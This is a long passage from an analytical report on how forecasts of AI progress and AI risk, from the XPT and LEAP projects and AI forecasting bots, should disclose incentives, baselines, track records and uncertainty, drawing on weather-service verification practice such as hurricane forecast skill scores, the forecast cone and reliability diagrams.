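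The skeptics' median of 80 hours, against 31 for the other group, partly reflects the pay rule, so the gap alone is not a good reason to trust the skeptics more. The organizers asked for three to ten hours a week and paid by the hour for up to ten, which comes to exactly 80 paid hours over eight weeks. They also gave the skeptics extra reading on the case for concern and question sessions with specialists in AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary reports that the skeptics also tended to spend more time on each question and meet deadlines more often, and suggests that they may simply be more conscientious.

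The hours and the reading list rule out the explanation that the skeptics arrived at 0.12% because they had never encountered the opposing arguments. In the survey at the end, each side could summarize the other's best arguments fairly well.

One commenter under the summary went further, saying that if an argument can't move a group of smart people with good forecasting records, that is a very strong sign it isn't good enough. This inference is weaker because the organizers picked skeptics who had still been below 1% in the XPT, a tournament built around four months of argument, and so selected people whom such arguments hadn't persuaded.

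Arithmetic also limits how far a skeptic can expect to move. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, because 10% × 1% is already 0.1%. Adversarial collaborations also often end without agreement. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had tried one, and only about 34% reported that anyone's beliefs had shifted. Another 24% reported no shift, and the researchers classed 41% of answers as "complicated".

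### Paying for honest answers

LEAP pays experts $2,000 a year for completing all the surveys, or $166.67 per survey. Superforecasters get half as much, and members of the public get $8 per survey. At the median recorded times, that comes to about $227 an hour for experts, $56 for superforecasters and $17 for the public. The team puts the public rate at $13.71 an hour, assuming each survey takes 35 minutes. These payments are flat, so forecasters earn the same whether they guess or forecast carefully.

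Forecasts made for flat pay can still be informative. The Good Judgment Project paid volunteers $150 for the first year and $250 for the second, plus $100 for coming back, however accurate they were. It also published leaderboards, and its forecasters did far better than chance. But a forecaster on flat pay loses no money by giving an answer that suits their employer or makes them look bold. LEAP therefore adds prizes for accuracy, based on proper scoring rules, under which people get their best expected score by reporting what they believe.

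The Brier score is one of these. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability p and reports q. If the event happens, the penalty is (1 − q)², and if it doesn't, the penalty is q². The penalty the forecaster should expect is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on the report. The first term is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so honest reporting gives the lowest expected penalty. Someone who believes the probability is 30% but reports 50% adds 0.2² = 0.04 to their expected penalty.

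A scoring rule that looks just as fair can reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. Suppose the penalty is the distance between the reported probability q and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. A forecaster who believes an event has a 30% chance then expects a penalty of 0.3(1 − q) + 0.7q = 0.3 + 0.4q, which is lowest when they report 0%. A publisher should name the scoring rule, because "we rewarded accuracy" could describe either this rule or one that rewards honest reports.

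Prizes can remove the incentive for honest forecasts that a proper scoring rule provides. Suppose ten people all believe an event is 60% likely, and the most accurate forecaster wins the whole prize. If all ten report 60%, each has a one in ten chance of winning. If one of them reports 100% instead, that person has a 60% chance of winning outright. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that large prizes for the top performers can encourage extreme forecasts, and they leave the full details of LEAP's scoring to later updates. Readers need those details, especially how many people win and how much.

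Even without that problem, the Brier score gives forecasters almost no incentive to be careful with small probabilities. Someone who agrees with the XPT superforecasters' 0.38% but reports the experts' 3% worsens their expected score by 0.0262², or about 0.0007. If the organizers paid $1,000 per point, the exaggeration would cost the forecaster 69 cents.

### Questions that can't resolve soon

For dates after 2030, the XPT used reciprocal scoring, which rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers. The reasoning is that if the others are careful and well informed, and you can't see their answers, the best way to predict them is to work the problem out carefully yourself. Murphy and colleagues cite earlier work by Karger in which similar pooled forecasts turned out to be accurate. Participants can also be paid right away, and the method tests whether each side understands the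 other.

Rewarding people for predicting other groups' forecasts has a serious weakness. Someone who thinks the risk is 20% and expects the superforecasters to say 0.5% earns the reward by predicting 0.5%. Nothing directly rewards them for estimating the 20% carefully, and that is the number that makes headlines. Participants with important private knowledge also have to set it aside when predicting people who lack it. And if every group makes the same mistake, everyone scores well.

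"Participants had incentives for accuracy" can describe very different incentives for two forecasts in the same report, so the publisher should state the incentive for each question. For a question about 2100, the accurate entry will often be "paid for predicting other people's answers" (reciprocal scoring) or "flat fee only". FRI didn't use reciprocal scoring in LEAP's first three surveys and is still running experiments to choose a method for such questions.

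### What replaces hours when the forecaster is an AI system

An AI model can produce a forecast in seconds, and the time a developer spends building a forecasting bot is a poor guide to its quality. Metaculus surveyed people who had entered bots in its fall 2025 tournament and got 39 responses. Build time had almost no correlation with score (r = 0.08). The ten best bots took from under 40 hours to more than four months of full-time work to build. A minimum of effort did seem to help, since everyone who reported at least 80 hours won money.

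The number of times a bot called a language model on each question was more informative. Winning bots averaged about 28 calls, split among research, forecasting, criticism and combining the answers, while the other bots averaged seven. This is also a correlation, and developers who pay for more calls may be better at building bots. Still, the number of calls is easy to record and is probably the closest thing a bot has to time spent thinking.

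A publisher should report the following for each AI forecaster:

| Entry | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Model, exact version and end date of its training data | A new version is a new forecaster, and a model may already have read the outcome |
| Other software around the model | In the fall 2025 tournament, the top five bots beat plain versions of the same models by 5 to 11 points per question |
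| Search access and sources | Winning bots used 1.75 research services on average, and the others used one |
| Number of runs, and how they were combined | The same model can give different answers to the same question |
| Full prompts | Different instructions can produce different forecasts |
| Crowd forecasts or market prices in view | The answer may be partly a copy |
| Later adjustments | Some developers cap extreme answers or recalibrate them |

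The entry on crowd forecasts and market prices is the easiest to overlook. Suppose a prediction market puts an event at 40%, and a model working alone would forecast 20%. Given the market price, the model publishes the midpoint, 30%. A reader who then averages the model's 30% with the market's 40%, meaning to weight the two sources equally, gets 35%, which gives the market three quarters of the weight.

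*Wisdom of the silicon crowd* (2024) separates the forecasts that models made on their own from those they made after seeing the human crowd's prediction. The researchers asked GPT-4 and Claude 2 each question three times and collected one forecast of each kind per run, which gave six forecasts per model per question. They also warned against comparing accuracy between this study and their first, because the timing and the prompts had changed.

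Human panels now also need some of these entries, because panelists may use AI. In an experiment with 991 people, an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, improved accuracy by 24% to 28%. A panelist with a current model may cover in ten minutes what took an hour in the XPT, so minutes recorded in 2022 and 2026 don't represent the same amount of work. If most of a panel consults the same model, their errors will also be more alike than those of the same number of independent forecasters. Organizers should ask panelists whether they used AI, which model they used, and whether they saw its forecast before settling on their own.

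## How weather services publish a forecast's accuracy

In the spring of 1884, J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, tried forecasting tornadoes for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States, usually twice a day. His published results showed that at least 94% of the forecasts were right in every month. The meteorologist Allan Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pooled them into one table:

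| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast none | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right on 28 forecasts of "tornado" and 2,680 of "no tornado", or 96.6% of his 2,803 forecasts. Two months after the results appeared, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time.

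Gilbert's forecaster is a baseline, and the usual way to compare a forecast with one is the skill score:

skill = (baseline's error − forecast's error) / baseline's error

A skill of 100% means a perfect forecast, 0% means one as accurate as the baseline, and a negative score means one less accurate than the baseline. Always forecasting "no tornado" would have been wrong 51 times. Finley was wrong 72 + 23 = 95 times, so his skill was (51 − 95)/51 = −86%.

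Another reasonable baseline is to issue 100 tornado forecasts at random. On average, 100 × 51/2,803 = 1.8 of them would be correct, leaving 98.2 false alarms and 49.2 missed tornadoes, a total of 147.4 errors. Finley's skill against this baseline is (147.4 − 95)/147.4 = 36%, the figure in *Finley Tornados*, a worked example from CAWCR, an Australian weather research center. The same forecasts are 86% worse than one baseline and 36% better than another, so a skill score means very little unless the publisher names the baseline.

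Most people would still prefer Finley's forecasts to Gilbert's "never a tornado", which warns nobody. A tornado followed 28% of Finley's warnings, compared with 1.8% of all cases. Gilbert's forecast scores better only because counting errors gives a missed tornado the same weight as a false alarm. Gilbert suggested leaving out the easy correct "no" forecasts, which gives Finley a score of 28/(28 + 72 + 23) = 23%. The philosopher C. S. Peirce took the share of tornadoes that Finley forecast (55%) and subtracted the share of tornado-free cases in which he gave a false alarm (2.6%), for a score of 52%. Peirce also calculated the average profit per forecast, which lets the user decide how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

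A high accuracy rate can mislead in the same way for AI forecasts. Someone who has answered 97% of yes-or-no questions about AI correctly may have done it by answering "no" whenever a question asked about a dramatic event.

### International rules

Meteorologists call the comparison of forecasts with what happened "verification." According to Allan Murphy, it received relatively little attention before 1880. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations' weather agency, now publishes rules for it in a manual that distinguishes standard practices from recommended ones (WMO, 2023).

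For ordinary computer forecasts, a World Meteorological Organization (WMO) commission defined a common set of scores and the procedures for calculating them. National and regional centers send their scores to a lead center at ECMWF, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which allows consistent comparisons. At a WMO meeting on verification, one speaker said that running such forecasts without verifying them was inconsistent with quality management.

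Seasonal forecasts are closer to AI forecasts, because there is only one summer a year to check. Weather centers get around this with hindcasts, in which they run the current version of the model on past years and compare the results with the weather that followed. The WMO's Standardised Verification System for Long-Range Forecasts specifies which scores and diagrams centers should submit, and in what format. To keep the comparison fair, it also calls for scores for raw or simply corrected forecasts, preferably leaving out forecasts adjusted using the model's past skill.

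Adoption was slow. According to WMO (2003), only four centers were displaying results from the system: Australia's, Canada's, Japan's and ECMWF. In WMO (2012), a team of experts concluded that the system had achieved its main aim of bringing "standards and rigour" to the verification of these forecasts. The team still wanted to review basic matters such as which years the hindcasts should cover.

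The WMO has some leverage because it designates official producing centers, which must meet criteria to qualify. WMO experts checked the long-range centers and found that all of them met the requirements for issuing forecasts regularly and for hindcast length. They postponed checking compliance on verification because the arrangements were changing. According to ECMWF, centers that produce forecasts a few weeks ahead agree to calculate scores by the WMO standard, supply their hindcasts and keep a public description of their system up to date. No organization designates official AI forecasters, so nobody can make disclosure a condition of that status.

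Hindcasts would be hard to copy too, because human panels and AI models may already know what happened.

### A yearly report on one forecaster's errors

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) issues a forecast every six hours for each tropical storm in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific. Each forecast gives the storm's predicted position and wind speed at eight times, from 12 to 120 hours ahead. After each season, the center publishes the errors in its forecasts. The latest *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) covers 2025.

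The baseline for a storm's position is CLIPER5, a simple statistical model. It knows where the storm is, how it is moving and how past storms behaved, but nothing about the current state of the atmosphere. These are the Atlantic results for 2025:

| Hours ahead | Forecasts scored | NHC's average error (nautical miles) | CLIPER5's average error | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 215 | 20.1 | 41.5 | 52% |
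| 48 | 148 | 53.4 | 190.6 | 72% |
| 120 | 64 | 162.0 | 438.5 | 63% |

The error at five days is eight times the error at 12 hours, yet the skill, meaning the improvement over a crude rule, is higher. A storm doesn't go far in half a day, so the crude rule does fairly well and leaves less room for improvement.

The 2025 wind speed forecasts show why readers need a baseline to tell whether forecasters got worse or storms got harder to forecast. The center's average error at 48 hours was 13.7 knots, 37% worse than its average for the previous five years. The baseline model also did 40% worse than usual, because 2025 had an unusually high share of storms that strengthened very fast. The center's skill was 41%, slightly above its usual 39%.

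Some meteorologists objected that CLIPER5 is a poor measure of forecast difficulty. The center found that from 1990 to 2009, CLIPER5's errors explained 67% of the yearly variation in the center's own 24-hour errors, but only 23% at five days. Cangialosi and colleagues therefore call the baseline "suitable, if imperfect" over a season and less useful for a single storm. An AI forecaster who uses "no change" as a baseline could run the same check after a few years.

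The report also explains the scoring rules. A forecast counts only if the storm was a tropical cyclone both when the center made the forecast and at the time it was for. If forecasters issue a special update between the regular ones, the center still scores the original forecast. The report compares models only on forecasts that all of them made. This rule mattered in 2025, when a model from Google DeepMind became available after the Atlantic season had begun. On the 135 forecasts that both the model and the center made, the model's 48-hour error was 41.4 nautical miles and the center's was 49.2. At five days, the center's error was slightly smaller, at 168.5 nautical miles compared with 173.1 for the model.

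The center also reports when it misses its targets. In 2025, its 48-hour errors exceeded the government's goals for both position (53.4 nautical miles against a goal of 52) and wind speed (13.7 knots against 10). It publishes the direction of its errors too. At five days, its Atlantic forecasts were on average 120 nautical miles too far to the east-northeast. AI forecasters could do the same, and in recent years they would have reported that their forecasts of progress were too slow.

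The NHC scores its forecasts against the best track, its own smoothed reconstruction of where the storm went. In this respect it is no more independent than the Forecasting Research Institute, which resolves its own questions. Outsiders can check the center's arithmetic, though, because it publishes a file of individual Atlantic forecast errors going back to 1970 (National Hurricane Center, 2026).

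### The forecast cone

The best-known use of this record is the white cone on hurricane maps. The National Hurricane Center draws a circle around each forecast position, and the cone encloses the area the circles sweep out along the forecast path. Each circle is just large enough to contain two thirds of the center's forecast errors over the previous five years, according to *Definition of the NHC Track Forecast Cone*. For the Atlantic in 2026, using errors from 2021 to 2025, the radius is 39 nautical miles at 24 hours, 62 at 48, 95 at 72 and 200 at 120.

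According to the National Hurricane Center, when the cone first appeared in 2002, its radius was the average error over ten years, and the two-thirds rule dates from 2007.

The cone's width comes entirely from past errors, so forecasters don't have to judge how confident they are about each storm. That makes the width hard to manipulate, but every storm in a season gets the same circles, however predictable its path is. The storm's center should fall outside any given circle one time in three, which people living just beyond the edge may not realize. The cone also shows where forecasts have stopped improving. Between 2019 and 2026, the 48-hour radius fell from 68 to 62 nautical miles, while the five-day radius rose from 198 to 200.

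In 2026 the center is testing a cone made of ellipses, which treats errors in a storm's speed separately from errors in its direction. It bases the axes on the 90th percentile of each kind of error and expects the storm to fall inside each ellipse 90% of the time. The description doesn't say whether the center calculated the two percentiles separately. If it did, and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the ellipse would contain the storm only about 74% of the time, because a storm can be inside both limits and still outside the ellipse. The axes would have to be about 30% longer to reach 90%. The center may well have allowed for this, and one more sentence in the description would make clear whether it did. The public could comment until November 30, 2026, according to the National Weather Service's *Soliciting Comments on the Experimental Tropical Cyclone Track and Error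 Cone Graphics* (2026).

Someone who forecasts AI benchmark scores a year ahead could draw a band the same way once they have several years of errors. The band would need to be lopsided if most of those errors were in the same direction.

### Reading a reliability diagram

The center also estimates the chance that an area of disturbed weather will become a tropical cyclone, in steps of 10%. To check such forecasts, meteorologists group them by the probability given and work out how often the event followed in each group. A reliability diagram plots the forecast probability along the bottom and the observed frequency up the side. A perfectly calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it mean the probabilities were too high, and points above it mean they were too low.

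Here are the numbers behind two such diagrams, for Atlantic forecasts covering the next 48 hours. The number of forecasts is in parentheses.

| Forecast chance | What happened in 2018 | What happened in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6% (291) | 2% (478) |
| 10% | 23% (96) | 4% (158) |
| 20% | 33% (63) | 7% (76) |
| 30% | 53% (38) | 28% (36) |
| 40% | 75% (27) | 10% (39) |
| 50% | 28% (20) | 41% (29) |
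| 60% | 80% (11) | 55% (29) |
| 70% | 89% (17) | 43% (44) |
| 80% | 100% (8) | 62% (18) |
| 90% | 100% (9) | 94% (13) |
| 100% | 100% (1) | 100% (1) |

In the National Hurricane Center's 2018 figures, nearly every point is above the diagonal. In its 2022 figures, most are below it, and cyclones formed after only 43% of the 70% forecasts. The forecasters probably did not become overconfident, since their average forecast was 15% in 2018 and 16% in 2022. The weather changed, with cyclones following about 26% of the forecasts in 2018 and 12% in 2022. One season is a small sample, even with 921 forecasts.

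The sample is also smaller than it looks. The center updates these forecasts every six hours, so one persistent disturbance can account for eight of them in two days, and the 44 forecasts of 70% may come from only a handful of disturbances. A series of questions about the same AI benchmark would have the same problem. The report's three-year diagrams are a better guide, and Cangialosi and colleagues describe the 48-hour Atlantic forecasts for 2023 to 2025 as well calibrated.

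The counts in parentheses also show how willing the forecasters were to commit themselves, which meteorologists call sharpness. Someone who answered 12% every time in 2022 would have been perfectly calibrated but unhelpful. Calibration diagrams therefore usually come with a plot of how often the forecaster used each probability, and a publisher who omits that plot leaves out the information about sharpness.

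A skill score covers both qualities. The center's Brier score for 2022, calculated from the rounded numbers in the table, was about 0.077. Forecasting 12% every time would have scored 0.102, so the center's skill was about 25%, even though its middle probabilities were far off that year. The baseline also had an unfair advantage, because nobody knew the 12% figure until the season was over.

### What a forecast file records about itself

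Most weather forecasts go from one computer to another and not to a person, so the metadata has to be in the file. The WMO's standard format for forecasts on a grid is GRIB2. A GRIB2 message for an ordinary forecast carries codes for the first six entries in this table, among other things. The last entry appears only when the forecast belongs to an ensemble, a set of related forecasts:

| Entry in the file | What it records | Equivalent for an AI forecast |
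|---|---|---|
| Originating center | Who issued the forecast | Publisher |
| Generating process | Which model made it | Panel, or AI model and version |
| Reference time | When the forecast starts | Date of the answers |
| Forecast time | How far ahead it looks | Forecast horizon |
| Production status | Operational, test or research | Real forecast or pilot question |
| Type of data | For example, an analysis of current conditions or a forecast | Forecast, scenario or projection |
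| Ensemble details | Which member this is, and how many there are | Number of forecasters or runs |

A forecast's valid time is the time it describes. When a forecast is for a single moment, a program calculates the valid time by adding the forecast time to the reference time. A 48-hour forecast that starts at midnight on December 5 is valid at midnight on December 7.

The file holds no accuracy score, but it identifies the forecast precisely enough for a user to look the score up elsewhere. ECMWF's *Using Verification Metrics alongside the Forecast* tells users to do so, especially for forecasts a month or more ahead. The arrangement would suit AI forecasts, because a publisher could keep one page of scores up to date and put only an identifier in each new release. It would also have prevented some of the confusion over "3.4 hours by December", because the date of the answers would have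 stayed with the number.

### Why the number of ensemble members matters

An ensemble is a set of forecasts made by the same system using slightly different starting conditions or versions of the model. If 15 of 50 forecasts in an ensemble produce rain, the chance of rain is about 30%.

An ensemble is reliable if the real weather behaves like one more member, drawn from the same range of possibilities. Suppose that range has variance σ². The average of M members then differs from the center of the range by chance, with variance σ²/M, and the real weather differs from the center with variance σ². The two differences are independent, so the expected squared error of the ensemble average is

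σ² + σ²/M = σ² × (1 + 1/M)

The same factor applies to the Brier score. If the true chance of rain is p, the share of members with rain has variance p(1 − p)/M and the outcome has variance p(1 − p), so the expected score is their sum, p(1 − p) × (1 + 1/M).

| Members (M) | 1 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected error, compared with an unlimited ensemble | 2 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.02 | 1.0001 |

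A system with 10 members will therefore score about 8% worse than an equally good one with 50, so anyone comparing the two needs to know their sizes. ECMWF's *Verification methodology* cautions that centers run hindcasts with different numbers of members, which affects their estimated quality. Size also limits how small a probability an ensemble can express. With 50 members, the smallest probability above zero is 2%, so such an ensemble could not produce the XPT superforecasters' 0.38%.

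The formula holds only if the ensemble is reliable. When every member moves a storm too slowly, adding members won't help, just as a bigger panel gains little when its members share the same mistakes. AI timeline models often come with thousands of simulated futures, but going from 1,000 simulations to 10,000 cuts the expected error by less than 0.1%. The remaining error depends on the assumptions that all the simulations share, which matter far more than the number of runs a publisher advertises.

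The formula also doesn't cover a language model asked for a probability five times. Each answer is an estimate of the probability, not a simulated outcome, so averaging the five only evens out the variation among them.

### "Completing the Forecast" and what followed

In 2006 the US National Research Council argued in *Completing the Forecast* that a weather forecast is incomplete without a description of its uncertainty. The council asked the National Weather Service to lead the rest of the field, including private companies, in producing that information, to work out with users how to present it, and to give everyone easy access to ensemble output, past forecasts and verification results.

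The weather service's hurricane center has since moved a good way in this direction. It changed the cone to the two-thirds rule in 2007. In 2007 and 2008 it tested probabilities for storm formation and scored them. The National Hurricane Center's *Graphical Tropical Weather Outlook* reports that the results suggested the center could distinguish three broad levels of likelihood. Its outlooks now give the percentage chance that a storm will form in the next two days and the next seven. It also publishes a flood map showing the water level that has a 10% chance of being exceeded at each place, calculated from an ensemble based on the center's own past errors. Some of this might have happened without the Research Council, since the center had already opened its verification pages in 2005. The official cone is still the same width whether a storm is easy or hard to forecast.

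Scoring the probabilities before deciding how finely to divide them seems worth copying for AI forecasts. If a forecaster's record supports only three levels of probability, a figure like 23% is too precise to publish.

### What carries over to AI

JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide by weather researchers, says its methods can easily be applied in other fields. The mathematics transfers easily, but other fields can have far fewer outcomes to check forecasts against. In 2025 the hurricane center made 1,385 storm-formation forecasts in two oceans and knew the outcome of each within about a week, while the XPT has resolved 38 questions in four years.

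A track record cannot show which extinction forecast is better. Humanity's survival to 2100 would be only slight evidence for the superforecasters' 0.38% over the experts' 3%. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 between the two would take about 113 independent Earths, all surviving to 2100.

In 2025 the same hurricane forecasters were generally well calibrated for the next 48 hours in the eastern Pacific, but their probabilities for the next seven days were too low across most of the range. If calibration can worsen between two days and seven, even a good record over one year is weak evidence about the next 78 years.

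Hurricane forecasts and AI forecasts differ in two more ways. CLIPER5 was fitted to Atlantic storms going back to 1931, and those storms are still a fair guide, whereas AI in 2015 is a poor guide to AI now. Forecasts also don't change what a hurricane does, but an AI forecast might change what governments do, and if they act on a warning and the disaster never comes, the forecaster looks wrong. The hurricane center avoids this problem by scoring its forecasts on where the storm went and not on how many people died, which depends partly on who evacuated. AI forecasters could likewise favor questions about what models can do over questions about harm, though companies react to capability forecasts too.

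| Weather practice | AI question due in a year or two | Single AI catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Skill against a named baseline | Works, for example against "no change" | Nothing to score |
| Reliability diagram with counts | Works once there are enough separate questions | Never fills up |
| Range based on past errors | Works after several years, with the direction of errors | No past errors |
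| Scoring the original forecast under fixed rules | Works | Can't be scored, but the publisher can still keep every version |
| Metadata in the file | Works | Works |

In the last column, the publisher should write "no record exists at this horizon" instead of leaving it blank, because a blank could also mean that the record is bad. Weather services rarely face this problem, since they can hold a product back until they have tested it for a season or two. Nobody can test a forecast for 2100 before governments have to decide what to do about AI.

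## Reporting the track record behind an AI forecast

The US hurricane center can print its errors beside its forecasts because one office forecasts the same quantities every six hours. AI forecasters have a much thinner record, and publishers often shrink it to a phrase such as "highly accurate forecasters". A reader needs six facts to judge a record. These are the entries for the XPT, drawn from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and a companion post:

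| What to report | Entry for the XPT |
|---|---|
| Whose record | Individual participants, groups and medians, each with its own score |
| Which questions | AI benchmarks and other signs of AI progress, renewable energy, carbon capture, bioweapons, nuclear weapons |
| Horizon | Up to three years, from mid-2022 to mid-2025 |
| How many resolved | 38 of 172 |
| Baseline | "No change", a continued trend, and educated members of the public |
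| When scored | 2025; the next batch resolves in 2030 |

The XPT's 3% estimate of the chance of extinction from AI is the median of 29 experts' forecasts, so it should appear with the track record of expert medians, preferably on AI questions. An average expert's score across all topics doesn't measure how accurate those medians are.

### How many questions it takes

A forecaster gives a probability, but the question resolves only as yes or no. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* that it therefore takes many questions to tell a good 70% forecast from a poor 60% one. The number of questions needed can be worked out from the Brier score.

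Suppose every event on a long list has a true probability of 70%. Forecaster A says 70% each time and forecaster B says 60%.

- If the event happens, A's penalty is 0.3² = 0.09 and B's is 0.4² = 0.16, so A gains 0.07 on B.
- If it doesn't, A's penalty is 0.7² = 0.49 and B's is 0.6² = 0.36, so A loses 0.13.

A's average lead is 0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01 per question. On any one question the lead is either 0.07 or −0.13. These values are 0.20 apart, so the standard deviation is 0.20 × √(0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 0.0917, nine times the lead itself. Over n independent questions, the standard error of the average lead is 0.0917/√n. By the usual convention, a lead is statistically significant when it reaches 1.96 standard errors:

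0.01 = 1.96 × 0.0917/√n, so n = (1.96 × 0.0917/0.01)² ≈ 323

Even with 323 questions, A has only a 50% chance of a significant win, because the observed lead will come out below 0.01 about half the time. An 80% chance requires about 660 questions, calculated by replacing 1.96 with 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80.

Bigger mistakes show up sooner. For events with a true probability of 70%:

| How far B's forecast is from 70% | Questions needed (1.96 standard errors) |
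|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,291 |
| 10 points | 323 |
| 20 points | 81 |
| 30 points | 36 |

With 38 questions, as in the XPT, only a forecaster who was wrong by at least about 29 points would stand out. LEAP asks five or six questions a month, so it will have asked around 200 by the end of its planned three years. Some of those will never resolve, and others won't until 2030 or later.

These calculations assume that the questions are independent and resolved correctly. Ten questions about ten coding benchmarks provide closer to one question's worth of evidence than ten. Even a few resolution errors also matter. Bosse and colleagues had AI agents resolve questions, and a human expert who checked 100 of them found two wrong yes-or-no answers. If 2% of outcomes are wrong at random, the events above will appear to happen 69.2% of the time, A's lead will shrink from 0.01 to 0.0084, and the number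 of questions needed will rise from 323 to about 464. A publisher should say who resolved the questions and how often a second check disagreed.

AI forecasters can be tested on many more questions than human panels can. Bosse and colleagues generated 1,499 questions in the fall of 2025 and resolved them a few months later. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.149 and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.179. About 29% of the questions resolved "yes", so someone who always answered 29% would have scored about 0.207. Gemini 3 Pro's skill against that baseline was 35%. Checking the answers by hand took 13 minutes per question, so checking the full set would take about 325 hours.

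Gemini 3 Pro came out after the team had finished its web research, so the team gave it the research from October and a made-up date. This is a sensible way to keep comparisons fair, but it makes the forecasts partly retrospective, and a publisher who quotes 0.134 should mention that in the date entry.

### What the XPT's 38 questions showed

The XPT's experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to be significant. But the average hides opposite weaknesses. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how much probability each group gave to what AI went on to do:

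| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| AI reaches gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters did so by more. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, where the experts did worse. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50.

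The AI rows favor the experts, but not conclusively. Multiplying each column's four probabilities gives about 0.0020 for the experts and 0.000031 for the superforecasters, a ratio of about 65. That would be strong evidence if the four outcomes were independent, but they aren't, since one unexpectedly fast stretch of progress in language models could explain them all. Treated as a single surprise, the outcomes favor the experts by a factor of between 2 and 4.

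Individual participants easily beat the public but lost to two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions concerned rare events, which didn't happen, or slow-moving quantities. Assuming no change works well for nuclear war but poorly for AI benchmarks, so the result is less damaging to AI forecasts than it seems, and a publisher should give the baseline comparison separately for each topic.

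The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that it beat a forecast of "no change" and no evidence that it beat the trend, a straight line drawn through past data. The trend is the most useful comparison for readers of AI forecasts, because a forecaster who can't beat it adds little to it.

Forecasts a year ahead have a better record. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's median answers with the actual results. The last column gives the skill score against a "no change" baseline.

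| Benchmark | Score when asked | Median forecast | Result | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | 73% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |

Even here, the baseline's date can change how skillful the forecast looks. Epoch AI lists a second starting score for SWE-Bench Verified, 71.7%, dated after OpenAI's o3 model appeared. With that baseline, a "no change" forecast misses by 9.2 points and the median forecast by 7.1, so the skill drops from 73% to 23%.

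### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

The XPT's organizers hoped that short-run results would show whose long-run forecasts to trust. They compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 questions with that participant's estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was significant.

In the XPT, the participants who forecast best up to 2025 didn't lean toward either the superforecasters' 0.38% or the experts' 3%. This result therefore doesn't support the argument that better forecasters think the risk is low, or that they see the danger more clearly.

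It is much weaker evidence that forecasting skill has nothing to do with judging long-run risk. Scores on 38 questions are a noisy measure of skill, and that noise shrinks any observed correlation between skill and risk estimates. Suppose the true correlation is 0.3, but only a quarter of the variation in people's scores reflects lasting skill and the rest is luck. The expected correlation would then be 0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15, about the smallest that would be significant with 169 people. The participants were also specialists and proven forecasters, so their skill probably varied less than the public's, and their scores came from questions on topics as different as AI and hydrogen prices.

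A record on AI benchmarks only covers how soon AI becomes capable. Whether capable AI would then kill everyone is a separate judgment, on which nobody has a record. One could still argue for giving the AI experts a little more weight, because they were less wrong about AI. In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, the skeptical and concerned participants disagreed largely about timing, and faster progress than expected is some evidence for the earlier dates.

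### Checking LEAP against events

In 2025 LEAP's median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Of the experts, 23% expected a score of at least 90%, which Murphy and colleagues call saturation. In September 2026 the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version of Tier 4.

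LEAP's question covers only the easier tiers, 1 to 3, so this doesn't formally resolve it. But a model that solves nearly all of the hardest problems is unlikely to fail a quarter of the easier ones. The median forecast looks far too low, with more than four years left before the question closes.

The Millennium Prize forecasts have aged just as quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports the answers of 277 experts, collected between August 18 and September 15, 2025. If the proof of the Riemann hypothesis resolves the question "Yes", as it probably should, these will be the scores:

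| AI solves or substantially helps solve one by the end of | Median expert | Middle half of experts | Median's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 3% to 20% | 0.81 |
| 2030 | 20% | 10% to 50% | 0.64 |
| 2040 | 60% | 30% to 81% | 0.16 |

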